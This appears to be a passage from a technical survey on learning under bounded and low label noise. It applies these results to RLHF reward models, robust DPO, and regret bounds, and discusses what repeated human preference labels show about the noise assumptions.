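Many of these algorithms need fewer labels if the data have a geometric margin γ, which means that no item lies within distance γ of the best half-space's boundary. This is different from the noise margin h, which restricts how evenly raters split on an item. Raters could be unanimous about an item very close to the boundary, or split 51 to 49 on one far away.

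Under a linear Bradley–Terry model, however, a geometric margin implies a noise margin, because it keeps every pair's reward gap above a minimum.

In 2024, Chandrasekaran and colleagues greatly reduced the number of labels an efficient algorithm needs. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025) did so independently in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. The example uses γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and h = 0.2, and omits constants and logarithms.

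| Method | Labels | Example | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 algorithm | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 10^13 | ρ_max + ε |
| Best efficient method before 2024 | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10^10 | ρ_max + ε |
| 2024 algorithms | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1,000,000 | ρ_max + ε |
| Unlimited computing time | 1/(hγ²ε) | 50,000 | best possible + ε |

When labels are flipped at a constant rate, the best efficient algorithms also need about 1/(γ²ε²) labels. There is evidence that efficient algorithms can't avoid the 1/ε² factor, even in this easier case.

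Chandrasekaran and colleagues call their algorithm the Perspectron. It processes one labelled item at a time and moves w in the direction y·x. The step is proportional to (1 − h)/(|w·x| + γ) if w agrees with the label and (1 + h)/(|w·x| + γ) if it doesn't. Dividing by |w·x| + γ offsets the extra influence that distant items had in the 2019 loss.

With h = 0.2, the numerators are 0.8 and 1.2. If w classifies an item correctly and raters mislabel it 40% of the time, the steps cancel on average, because 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.4 × 1.2. If raters mislabel the item less often, or if w classifies it incorrectly, the average step pushes w toward the right answer. Cleaner labels therefore can't skew this algorithm's result the way they skew simple averaging.

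A second version lets the ceiling fall with distance from the boundary along a known curve, such as the logistic function. With about 1/(γ²ε⁴) labels, its error is within ε of the average ceiling instead of the highest one. If raters follow the curve exactly, the average ceiling equals the lowest possible error, so the gap disappears.

### Low noise and the pattern of mistakes

For arbitrary items, the low-noise condition makes efficient learning even harder. With a = 1 and C = 1, for example, the condition allows raters to split 51 to 49 on 1% of items if they are unanimous on the rest. The best possible error is then below 0.005, but the ceiling is 0.49. Nasser and Tiegel use distributions like this, with the noisy items becoming rarer and closer to coin flips as d grows. They show that, for any fixed a, no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error noticeably below 1/2.

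Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm under low noise. It works for half-spaces through the origin when the items are well spread, as they are under many distributions, including the Gaussian. The average of y·(w·x) is never negative for the best half-space, however the learner weights the items, but some weighting makes it negative for any other half-space. The algorithm looks for such weightings in thin slices near the current boundary and uses them to correct w.

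The algorithm needs about (d/ε)^(K/α) labels, where α = a/(1 + a), K is a constant, and ε is the share of items on which the learned rule differs from the best one. Some dependence on 1/α in the exponent is unavoidable. Ge and colleagues' positive result for linear rewards, described earlier, uses this algorithm.

The pattern of the noise can matter more than its amount. In *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026) study Gaussian data in which only a small share p of items lies on one side of the boundary. They assume that mistakes become rarer with distance from the boundary, as they often do in crowdsourced data, but that labels at the boundary can be wrong half the time. Under this assumption, averaging only the items with the rarer label finds a good direction from about d/p labels.

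Under constant flips, the best known efficient method needs about d/p² labels to reach an error of order p. With d = 100 and p = 0.01, that is a million labels instead of 10,000. Constant flips spread false instances of the rare label throughout the dataset, whereas mistakes near the boundary put them close to the real ones. When pairs of answers are shown in random order, both labels are equally common, so this saving doesn't apply.

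### Learning linear utilities from choices

Economists face the same problem when they estimate people's preferences from their choices. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) describes each option by a list of features and assumes that a person prefers the option with the higher weighted sum. The person sometimes picks the other option, with a probability that varies from pair to pair but never exceeds a ceiling. If we treat the difference between the two lists as the item, the task is to learn a half-space through the origin under bounded noise.

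Echenique and colleagues distinguish between predicting a person's choices and recovering the preferences behind them. When the flip rate is constant, as in Angluin and Laird's model, a guarantee for one implies a guarantee for the other, because the share of mispredicted choices depends only on the share of misordered pairs. Under bounded noise, a rule guaranteed to mispredict at most a share ρ_max + ε of choices can still misorder many pairs. In the example with a ceiling of 0.4 and an average flip rate of 0.05, a rule that mispredicts 40% of choices misorders between 35% and 45% of pairs.

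A learner can order most pairs correctly without estimating the weights accurately. Ge and colleagues prove that, for many distributions of pairs, no polynomial number of random comparisons is enough to estimate the weights, even without noise. For example, if the two answers in every pair are equally polite, the choices contain no information about the weight on politeness. But if the learner can choose which pairs to show, it can estimate the weights efficiently, with or without noise.

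The computing problem also disappears if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, because the logistic loss is convex and the true weights minimize its expected value. Echenique and colleagues fitted this model separately to each of 100 people, using about 100 choices per person between money now and ten dollars later. It mispredicted 7.5% of their remaining choices on average, or 6.3% when the fit also used response times. But if mistakes depend on something other than the reward gap, such as which answer is longer, logistic regression can converge to the wrong weights. For arbitrary pairs, no known efficient algorithm can then guarantee an error below the ceiling.

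## 2023 to 2026: reward models trained on human preferences

To train a chatbot on human comparisons, a company uses people's votes between answers to fit a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score. It then uses the scores to improve the chatbot, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling several answers and returning the one that scores highest. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the goal is a better chatbot rather than accurate vote prediction, the natural measure of failure is regret, the true reward lost by acting on the estimated scores.

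In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed a simple reward model, a weighted sum of d features from the last layer of a language model. Votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood, which amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. The squared error of the estimated reward gaps, averaged over the n training pairs, is then at most of order d/n.

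A chatbot that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward will pick a wrong one only if the estimate puts that answer level with or ahead of the best one. The reward it loses, called the regret, is therefore at most the error in the estimated gap between the two answers. If gap errors are typically of size √(d/n), the regret is at most of that order too, whatever the noise. With d = 100 and n = 100,000, that is about 0.032, ignoring constants.

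However, the errors are known to be small only on pairs like those in the training data. Suppose answer A has a reward 1 higher than answer C, and raters have compared C only once, with A. C wins that vote with probability 0.27, and if it does, maximum likelihood scores C above A. So the expected regret is at least 0.27, no matter how many votes the learner has on other answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that on some problems the plain method has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

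Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers an answer's score when there is little data about it. If the data cover good answers well enough, the regret is of order √(d/n), which they show is close to the best possible worst-case rate. They also compare two ways of using a rater's ranking of several answers. One splits each ranking into pairs, as the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, did. The other fits a model of the whole ranking, and its estimates have lower variance when n is large.

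### Margins as reward gaps

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair with reward gap δ has

|2η − 1| = 2σ(δ) − 1 = tanh(δ/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Bounded noise with margin h therefore means that every gap is at least ln((1 + h)/(1 − h)), which is 1.1 for h = 0.5.

| Gap δ | Raters who prefer the better answer | Margin h | Labels needed to find the majority, about | Error in δ if the estimate of η is off by 0.01 |
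|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.05 | 400 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 17 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 1 | 0.57 |

When the reward gap δ is small, the preference probability η differs from 1/2 by about δ/4. The low-noise condition therefore has the same exponent a whether we state it for probabilities or for reward gaps.

If the chatbot chooses between two answers whose rewards differ by δ, a wrong choice loses δ in reward and adds tanh(δ/2) to the excess error. The ratio of lost reward to added error rises from 2 for tiny gaps to about 4.2 at δ = 4. So if no gap exceeds 4, the regret is between 2 and 4.2 times the excess error, and the rates for classification also apply to the regret.

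Large gaps make it easy to learn which answer is better but, as the last column of the table shows, hard to learn by how much, because nearly all the votes go one way. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, conclude from this that accurate reward values require comparisons between answers that are fairly close. They also point out that picking the best answer requires only ranking the answers correctly. The best pairs to label therefore depend on how the developer will use the scores.

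### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, add another source of noise. A rater's preference follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the dataset records the opposite preference with a known probability ρ below 1/2. The combined margin is

|2η − 1| = (1 − 2ρ)·tanh(δ/2).

A label-flip rate of ρ = 0.1 lowers the margin for a reward gap of 1 from 0.46 to 0.37. Flips make every pair noisier, but some pairs had nearly random labels even without them.

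The method adapts DPO, in which the language model's own probabilities imply a reward for each answer. Let z be the implied reward gap in favour of the answer that the label favours, and let ℓ(z) be the logistic loss. Robust DPO replaces ℓ(z) with

( (1 − ρ)·ℓ(z) − ρ·ℓ(−z) ) / (1 − 2ρ).

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label. A statistical query learner can make the same correction for flips that occur at a constant rate. Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the corrected loss also equals ℓ(z) − ρz/(1 − 2ρ). The extra term adds a constant push toward every observed label, including the flipped ones, but the correct labels outnumber those.

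For policies whose log probabilities are linear in d features, and with good coverage, the regret is at most of order

(1/(1 − 2ρ))·√(d/n).

The bound still falls as n^(−1/2). The flips only multiply it, by a factor of 5 when ρ = 0.4, so the learner needs 25 times as many labels to reach the same bound. If the features of the sampled answers don't vary enough in every direction, the bound has another term that falls only as n^(−1/4).

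Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training a small language model to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO averaged a reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and label smoothing, a common remedy for noisy labels, averaged 0.83.

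Because the clean labels in this test always favour the better review, the flipped data satisfy bounded noise with h = 0.2. The test is therefore easier than the theory's setting, where near ties would remain. The flip rate is also known here, whereas a developer using real votes would have to tune it.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry noise can also leave the form of a learning curve unchanged. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from those noiseless raters would have given, so the average margin was about 0.33. The learning curve still followed the square-root-logarithmic trend found with noiseless labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only if there are more comparisons.

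### Exponential rates from reward gaps

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, use reward gaps to get a much faster rate. As in AURORA, the rate depends on how far the best answer's reward exceeds the others', but here the learner has a fixed dataset and can't choose which comparisons to request. The setting has finitely many prompts and answers, and rewards are linear in known features.

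Their algorithm, RL-LOW, works in three steps:

1. For each pair of answers that raters have compared, it turns the share of wins into an estimated reward gap by taking the log odds. It first limits extreme shares, using a known bound on the rewards.
2. To estimate the gap between any two answers, it writes the difference in their features as a weighted sum of the differences for compared pairs, then takes the same weighted sum of the estimated gaps. It chooses the weights w that minimize the variance.
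3. For each prompt, it picks the answer whose estimated gap over every other answer is at least zero.

Let N_j be the share of the dataset spent on compared pair j. The variance of an estimated gap is roughly γ/n, where γ = Σ w_j²/N_j. For each prompt k and each answer i other than the best, let Δ(k, i) be the best answer's lead over i, and let γ(k, i) be the value of γ for that gap. The hardness of the problem is

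H = max over k and i of γ(k, i)/Δ(k, i)².

Once n is large enough, the expected regret is at most exp(−n/(C·H)), where C depends only on the bound on the rewards.

For example, suppose there is one prompt and the best answer leads the runner-up by 0.5. If all votes compare these two answers, then γ = 1 and H = 4. If instead half the votes compare the best answer with a much worse third answer, and the other half compare the runner-up with that third answer, the estimate adds up two gaps, each based on half the data, so γ = 4 and H = 16. The learner then needs four times as many votes for the same guarantee.

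Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound for problems in which one wrong answer is at least four times as hard to rule out as any other. For each such problem, there is a second one with the same features and comparisons but different reward weights. Its hardness is between H and 8H, and a different answer is best on the hardest prompt. For any algorithm, the expected regrets on the two problems sum to at least exp(−n/(C′·H)) once n is large enough. So no algorithm can improve the exponent's dependence on H for all problems, although the constants C and C′ differ.

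This is consistent with the worst-case rate of √(d/n), because the hardest problem for that bound has reward gaps that shrink as n grows. RL-LOW has a worst-case regret of order n^(−1/2).

The assumptions are restrictive because every prompt must have a unique best answer, and the compared pairs must contain enough information to determine every gap. The maximum in H makes the guarantee depend on the hardest prompt. For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts with two answers each, the features of different prompts are unrelated, and the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The smallest gap is then about 0.001, γ is 1,000, and H is about a billion.

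The exponential bound gives no useful guarantee for such a dataset with 100,000 votes. The low-noise condition is more informative because, with m = 100 votes per prompt, the argument for plug-in rules with a = 1 gives a regret of order 1/m, or 0.01.

### A low-noise condition on the best answer

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, allow nonlinear rewards and infinitely many prompts. They assume that raters are rarely split almost evenly between the best answer and another. For each other answer, the share of prompts on which raters prefer the best answer with probability at most 1/2 + u must be at most a constant times u^a.

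Under Bradley–Terry, this implies that, for some constant C, the best answer leads the runner-up by at most u on at most a fraction C·u^a of prompts. Luo and colleagues use the parameter α = a/(1 + a). The case α = 1 corresponds to bounded noise, where raters may still split 75 to 25 on every pair, although Luo and colleagues describe it as noiseless.

Let Q be the squared error of the estimated rewards, summed over the answers to a prompt and averaged over prompts. Their theorem holds for any method of estimating rewards. In this notation, the regret is at most a constant times

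Q^((1+a)/(3+a)).

The proof splits the prompts by whether the best answer leads by more than a threshold u. Prompts with a lead of at most u make up a share of at most C·u^a, and the proof bounds the loss on each by u. On the other prompts, a wrong choice requires a total error of at least u, which occurs on a share of at most about Q/u² of all prompts. The proof bounds the loss on each of these by the largest possible reward. The total loss is therefore at most of order u^(1+a) + Q/u², and minimizing this bound over u gives the exponent above.

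Charging the largest possible reward is wasteful, since a wrong choice can't cost more than the error that caused it. The splitting lemma for plug-in rules avoids this, and it adapts easily to rewards. Let L be the reward lost on a prompt. L is at most the error in the estimated gap between the best answer and the chosen one, and the average square of that error is at most 2Q. Splitting the prompts at L = u, instead of by distance from 1/2, then bounds the regret by C·u^(1+a) + 2Q/u, and the best u gives a regret of order

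Q^((1+a)/(2+a)).

Splitting by L also covers prompts where the model picks the third-best answer, which can be worse than the best by more than u even when the top two are nearly tied. Without a noise condition, L is still at most the error, so the regret is at most √(2Q).

The next table leaves out constants and uses Q = 0.0001.

| a | Exponent in Luo and colleagues | Bound | Exponent from the splitting lemma | Bound |
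|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.046 | 1/2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.01 | 2/3 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.0022 | 4/5 | 0.00063 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

At a = 1, the published exponent is 1/2, the same as without any condition. The theorem therefore improves on the condition-free bound only if a is above 1, but rewards that vary smoothly from prompt to prompt typically give a = 1. The idea behind the theorem is still sound, because the sharper split gives a benefit for every a above 0.

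### Why the final bound is still slow

To get a rate in the number of labels N, Luo and colleagues also bound Q for a deep neural network. If the reward has β derivatives and the input has d dimensions, Q is at most of order N^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. The regret is then of order

N^( −β(1+a) / ((2β+d)(3+a)) ).

This rate is always slower than N^(−1/2), because β/(2β + d) is below 1/2 and (1 + a)/(3 + a) is below 1. Luo and colleagues call it faster in comparison with their bound without the condition.

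With β = 2 and d = 10, the regret bound falls like N^(−1/21) with no noise condition, N^(−1/14) for a = 1 and N^(−1/7) under bounded noise. Halving the bound takes about two million times as many labels with no noise condition, 16,384 times as many for a = 1 and 128 times as many under bounded noise.

Part of the slowness comes from the bound on Q. The proof controls the training loss with Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the fact that functions with nearly the same logistic loss make similar predictions. Sun and colleagues prove a faster rate for the predicted preference probabilities of a neural reward model. Up to logarithmic factors, its exponent is (1 + κ)β/((1 + κ)β + d), where κ is a regularity constant. For κ = 1, the exponent in the example is 2/7, twice the 1/7 for Q.

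If Q fell at that rate, the splitting lemma would give a regret of order N^(−4/21) for a = 1. Halving the regret would then take about 38 times as many labels, instead of 16,384 times as many.

Both the neural-network bound on Q and Zhu and colleagues' bound depend on good coverage. Luo and colleagues require that the comparisons connect all the answers well. If raters compare one of four answers only once, the bound on that answer's reward error may not shrink, even when the model predicts the training votes well.

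### An experiment with ambiguous labels

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of unclear preferences on synthetic data. Each prompt is a random point in 10 dimensions with two possible answers, whose rewards are 2·sin(s) and −2·sin(s), where s is a nonlinear function of the prompt. They trained a network with four layers of width 64 on 16,384 comparisons. They replaced the preference probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 for between 10% and 80% of the pairs, then measured regret on clean test data.

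Regret rose and varied more from run to run as the share of ambiguous pairs grew. The result was similar for Bradley–Terry and Thurstone preferences. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence for filtering out ambiguous comparisons.

But the experiment doesn't test the exponent a. The random probabilities average 1/2 and have nothing to do with which answer is better. If a share m of pairs gets them, the probability that a vote favours the first answer becomes

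(1 − m)·η(x) + m/2.

This multiplies every margin by 1 − m, exactly as constant flips at rate m/2 would. The gap between the two rewards is 4·sin(s), which crosses zero smoothly, so a = 1 before and after the change. At m = 0.8, every margin shrinks to a fifth of its size, and finding the majority near a tie takes 25 times as many labels. The setting is therefore close to that of robust DPO, with flip rates from 5% to 40%. Testing the exponent would require changing how many prompts have small gaps and measuring how regret falls as N grows.

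The results also don't settle whether filtering helps. The ambiguous labels were pure noise, so removing them would obviously help. But real near ties still contain a little information about which answer is better, and they are the most informative pairs for estimating reward values.

### Fast rates from a penalty

RLHF usually doesn't train a chatbot to pick the highest-scoring answer every time. It also penalizes the chatbot for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model before RLHF. The objective is

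average reward − λ·KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the chatbot's policy, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/λ). Compared with π₀, it shifts probability toward answers with higher r(y) but keeps some on every answer that π₀ might give.

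Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that this penalty produces fast rates without any noise condition. In each round, their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and one from π₀, collects a vote between them, refits the rewards by maximum likelihood, and switches to the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were correct. Its total regret over T rounds grows like log T, whereas without the penalty the worst-case regret grows like √T. With a fixed dataset, reaching a regret of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels instead of 1/ε².

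Consider two answers that are equally likely under π₀ and whose rewards differ by g. The optimal policy picks the better one with probability σ(g/λ). If the learner uses an estimated gap with error e instead, the objective falls by at most

e²/(8λ).

With λ = 0.1, an error of 0.1 causes a loss of at most 0.0125, and an error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 0.000125. The loss depends on the squared error, which falls at the rate d/n for linear rewards with good coverage. A near tie causes no trouble because the optimal policy picks each answer with probability close to one half. Without the penalty, an arbitrarily small error can change which answer is chosen.

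The algorithm also doesn't need pessimism or deliberate exploration. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for any answer is within a factor of e^(1/λ) of π₀'s, so sampling from π₀ covers every answer the optimal policy might produce. However, the same factor appears in the regret bound, and it is about 22,000 for λ = 0.1.

The other limitation is that this regret compares the learner with the best penalized policy, which sometimes gives the worse answer because of the penalty. In the two-answer example, that policy gets up to 0.28λ less reward than always giving the better answer. This loss remains however much data the learner has, unless λ shrinks.

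If we measure the true reward lost instead, the noise condition matters again. Let Q now be the mean squared error of the estimated gap. If the error is below half the true gap g, the policy picks the worse answer with probability at most e^(−g/(2λ)), which matters only when g is not much larger than λ. Under the low-noise condition, these near ties cost a constant times λ^(1+a) in total. Larger errors add at most 4Q/λ on prompts where g is above λ. The total is of order

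λ^(1+a) + Q/λ,

and the best λ gives Q^((1+a)/(2+a)), the same exponent as the splitting lemma. With no noise condition, the exponent is 1/2. The penalty thus gives a fast rate by changing the target, and a developer who wants the best answer every time still benefits from clear preferences.

### Flipped labels on well-separated data

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, assume that prompts fall into two well-separated clusters. They represent each prompt by a point on a sphere, taken from the language model's last layer, and each cluster lies around a different direction. One of two fixed answers is correct for the first cluster and the other answer for the second. Each training label is flipped with probability ρ.

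A parameter γ measures how tightly the points cluster. If the two directions are far enough apart, the share of new prompts on which the trained model prefers the wrong answer is, with high probability, at most a constant times

exp( −d·γ²/(5(2 + γ)) ),

as long as ρ is below 1/2 by at least a constant times ((2 + γ)/γ)·√(log N/N). With N = 10,000 and γ = 1, ignoring that constant, this allows flip rates up to about 41%. For d = 512, the exponential is about 10^(−15) when γ = 1 but 0.47 when γ = 1/8, so the guarantee is useful only for tight clusters.

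The theorem covers the early steps of training, before the loss has changed much. To a first approximation, those steps move the model in the direction of the average of label times embedding. Flipping labels at a constant rate ρ shrinks that average by a factor of 1 − 2ρ but does not change its direction, and the random error in the average falls like 1/√N. The number of labels needed therefore grows like 1/(γ²(1 − 2ρ)²), up to logarithmic factors.

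The low error comes mostly from the geometric margin, since hardly any prompts lie near the boundary between the clusters. The flips satisfy bounded noise with h = 1 − 2ρ, but here the noise condition only determines how many labels the learner needs to find the right direction. The error bound doesn't keep falling as N grows.

Im and Li expect the theorem to hold with the average flip rate when the rate varies across prompts. That is safe if the rates are unrelated to the embeddings. Otherwise, cleaner labels in one part of the data can pull the average in the wrong direction, as in the earlier example with accuracy and length.

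They also trained Llama language models on statements about various traits, flipping up to half of the labels. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average embeddings of the two groups of statements were 5.1 apart for one trait and 18.3 apart for another. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates on the better-separated trait. A version trained to follow instructions separated the groups more widely and was more robust to flipped labels, while a smaller model separated them less and was less robust. Pairs of free-form chatbot answers are a harder case because no fixed pair of replies applies to every prompt.

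### Larger gaps and better coverage

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, combine reward gaps and coverage in one bound. If a reward model misorders a pair with a gap of at least k, its error on that gap is at least k. So the share of misordered pairs is at most the share with gaps below k plus Q/k², where Q is the mean squared gap error. Under low noise with exponent a, the best k gives a bound of order Q^(a/(2+a)). This exponent is smaller than the one for regret because a mistake on a near tie counts as much as any other mistake.

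Their bound on the gap error is inversely proportional to what they call connectivity. Connectivity is low if two reward functions that the learner is considering can nearly agree on all the training comparisons and still disagree strongly about the test answers. For linear rewards, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, much like the coverage conditions above.

In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. This raised the smallest gap to 0.125, which is still a margin of only 0.06. With few comparisons, accuracy was substantially higher than with the original scores, mostly because of improvement on the closest pairs. The advantage faded as the number of comparisons grew.

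Larger gaps can also reduce coverage. When Pukdee and colleagues multiplied all rewards by a constant, the gaps grew but connectivity fell. Choosing comparisons to improve connectivity raised accuracy when the gaps were large but made little difference when they were small.

They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on prompts from one of these, UltraFeedback.

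| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had smaller gaps than the two safety-focused datasets but gave better results, probably because its comparisons were more like the test pairs. UltraFeedback, which had the largest gaps and moderate connectivity, gave the best results.

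These learned gaps are not evidence that raters agree, because a linear model with thousands of features can fit 10,000 single votes with very large gaps, even on pairs that would split a larger group of raters almost evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 9 would mean a margin above 0.999, with fewer than one rater in 5,000 preferring the worse answer, but the models got between 18% and 26% of the test pairs wrong.

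## What repeated human labels show about the assumption

To check either noise condition directly, we need labels from several people for the same items. One vote per pair doesn't show how a group of raters would split, because a vote for the first answer could come from a pair with η = 0.99 or one with η = 0.51.

### What an agreement rate can show

Suppose two raters, chosen independently from the same population, label item x. Let h(x) = |2η(x) − 1| be that item's own margin. The raters agree if both answer 1 or both answer 0, which has probability

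η(x)² + (1 − η(x))² = (1 + h(x)²)/2.

The average agreement rate A determines the mean of h(x)², which is 2A − 1, but not how the noise is spread across items.

For example, A = 73% gives a mean of 0.46. Raters could split 84 to 16 on every item, so that h(x) ≈ 0.68 throughout and bounded noise holds. But they could also be unanimous on 46% of items and evenly split on the other 54%, in which case bounded noise fails for every h and low noise fails for every a above 0.

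The agreement rate A limits how large h can be, because a margin of at least h on every item implies that A is at least (1 + h²)/2. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that people comparing the persuasiveness of two arguments agreed with each other 56% of the time. That rate implies a mean h(x)² of about 0.12, which rules out bounded noise with h above 0.35. At most 48% of those pairs could have had a margin of 0.5 or more. High agreement does not guarantee a positive lower bound on h, since even at 99% agreement, 2% of items could have a margin of zero.

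A third rater doesn't help separate the two cases above. Three raters all agree with probability (1 + 3h(x)²)/4, and the average of this over items again depends only on the average of h(x)². Four raters are enough, because they split 2–2 with probability 3(1 − h(x)²)²/8, which gives even splits on 11% of items in the first case and 20% in the second. More generally, *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that t votes per item are enough to estimate the averages of η, η² and so on up to ηᵗ.

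### How many votes it takes

Nearly even votes are an unreliable sign that an item is close to a coin flip when each item has few votes. With ten votes per item, an item with η = 0.7 splits 5–5 about 10% of the time, and an exact coin flip does so only 25% of the time. A dataset with h = 0.4 on every item would therefore appear to contain many coin flips.

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019), Vinayak, Kong and colleagues study how well the distribution of η can be estimated from t votes per item. They measure error as the average distance probability must move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. Treating each item's vote share as its η gives an error of order 1/√t, no matter how many items there are. Maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution of η that makes the observed vote counts most likely, gives an error of order 1/t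 when t is at most about the logarithm of the number of items.

No method can do much better in that range, because for every t there is some distribution on which the expected error exceeds 1/(4t). With four votes per item, that is 0.06, about the difference between a 50–50 split and a 56–44 split. Even with a million items, four votes each are too few to determine how many items are that close to even.

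Two older datasets have many more votes per item. CIFAR-10H (2019) has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI (2020) has 100 labels for each of 4,645 questions about short texts. For an item with η = 1/2, the standard error of the vote share is 0.07 with 50 votes and 0.05 with 100. But neither dataset provides much evidence about preferences. Most of the photographs have an obvious answer, and most ChaosNLI items were chosen because only three of five earlier annotators had agreed on them.

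A similar study of chatbot answers would be affordable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of one annotated preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At that price, 100 votes on each of 500 randomly chosen pairs would cost $5,000 to $35,000.

### Preference datasets with several raters

Most public preference data can't support even the simplest of these checks. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that many open datasets have diverse annotators, but each annotator rates a different set of answers.

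MultiPref, one of the exceptions, has 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field, and there are 227 raters in total. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters per pair.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted the pairs on which raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

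If we ignore ties, two different noise patterns would each produce some disagreement among four raters on 39% of pairs. In one, 12% of people dissent on every pair, which is bounded noise with h = 0.77. In the other, 45% of pairs are exact coin flips and everyone agrees on the rest.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these pairs, or about 2.5% of the whole dataset, the experts picked one answer and the crowdworkers picked the other.

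If raters as a whole split evenly on a pair and nobody calls a tie, the chance that both experts prefer one response and both crowdworkers prefer the other is at least 1/8. For a 60–40 split, it is at least 0.115. Pairs with a split closer than 60–40 and no ties can therefore make up at most about 0.025/0.115, or 22%, of MultiPref. For comparison, a Bradley–Terry model whose reward gaps follow a standard normal distribution would put 31% of pairs in that range.

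This limit doesn't apply to pairs that many people would call a tie. If half of all raters would call a pair a tie, the same pattern of votes becomes 16 times rarer, and the count is consistent with any number of such pairs. Ties seem to be common in MultiPref. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs, but that figure includes pairs where one expert picked a winner and the other called a tie, so we can't use it in the agreement formula for two labels.

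Jha's results don't support the idea that near coin flips come mostly from evenly matched models and that a developer could therefore avoid them by pairing strong models with weak ones. The majority labels of experts and crowdworkers differed on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models and on 51.4% of pairs from the most widely separated ones.

More careful raters wouldn't remove most of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues examined by hand samples of the pairs of answers that raters disagreed on. Differences in length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed in 14% and 24%.

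The amount of noise also depends on how a developer generates the answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that answers sampled independently from a model tend to express similar values. They instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, and collected 233,319 comparisons this way. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers. More varied answers can produce clearer preferences, but also more even splits if people's values differ. An estimate of h from answers generated one way may therefore be wrong for answers generated another way.

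### Raters who change their answers

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same content twice on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the ratings differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases, although the matched requests were less alike. One person rated the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

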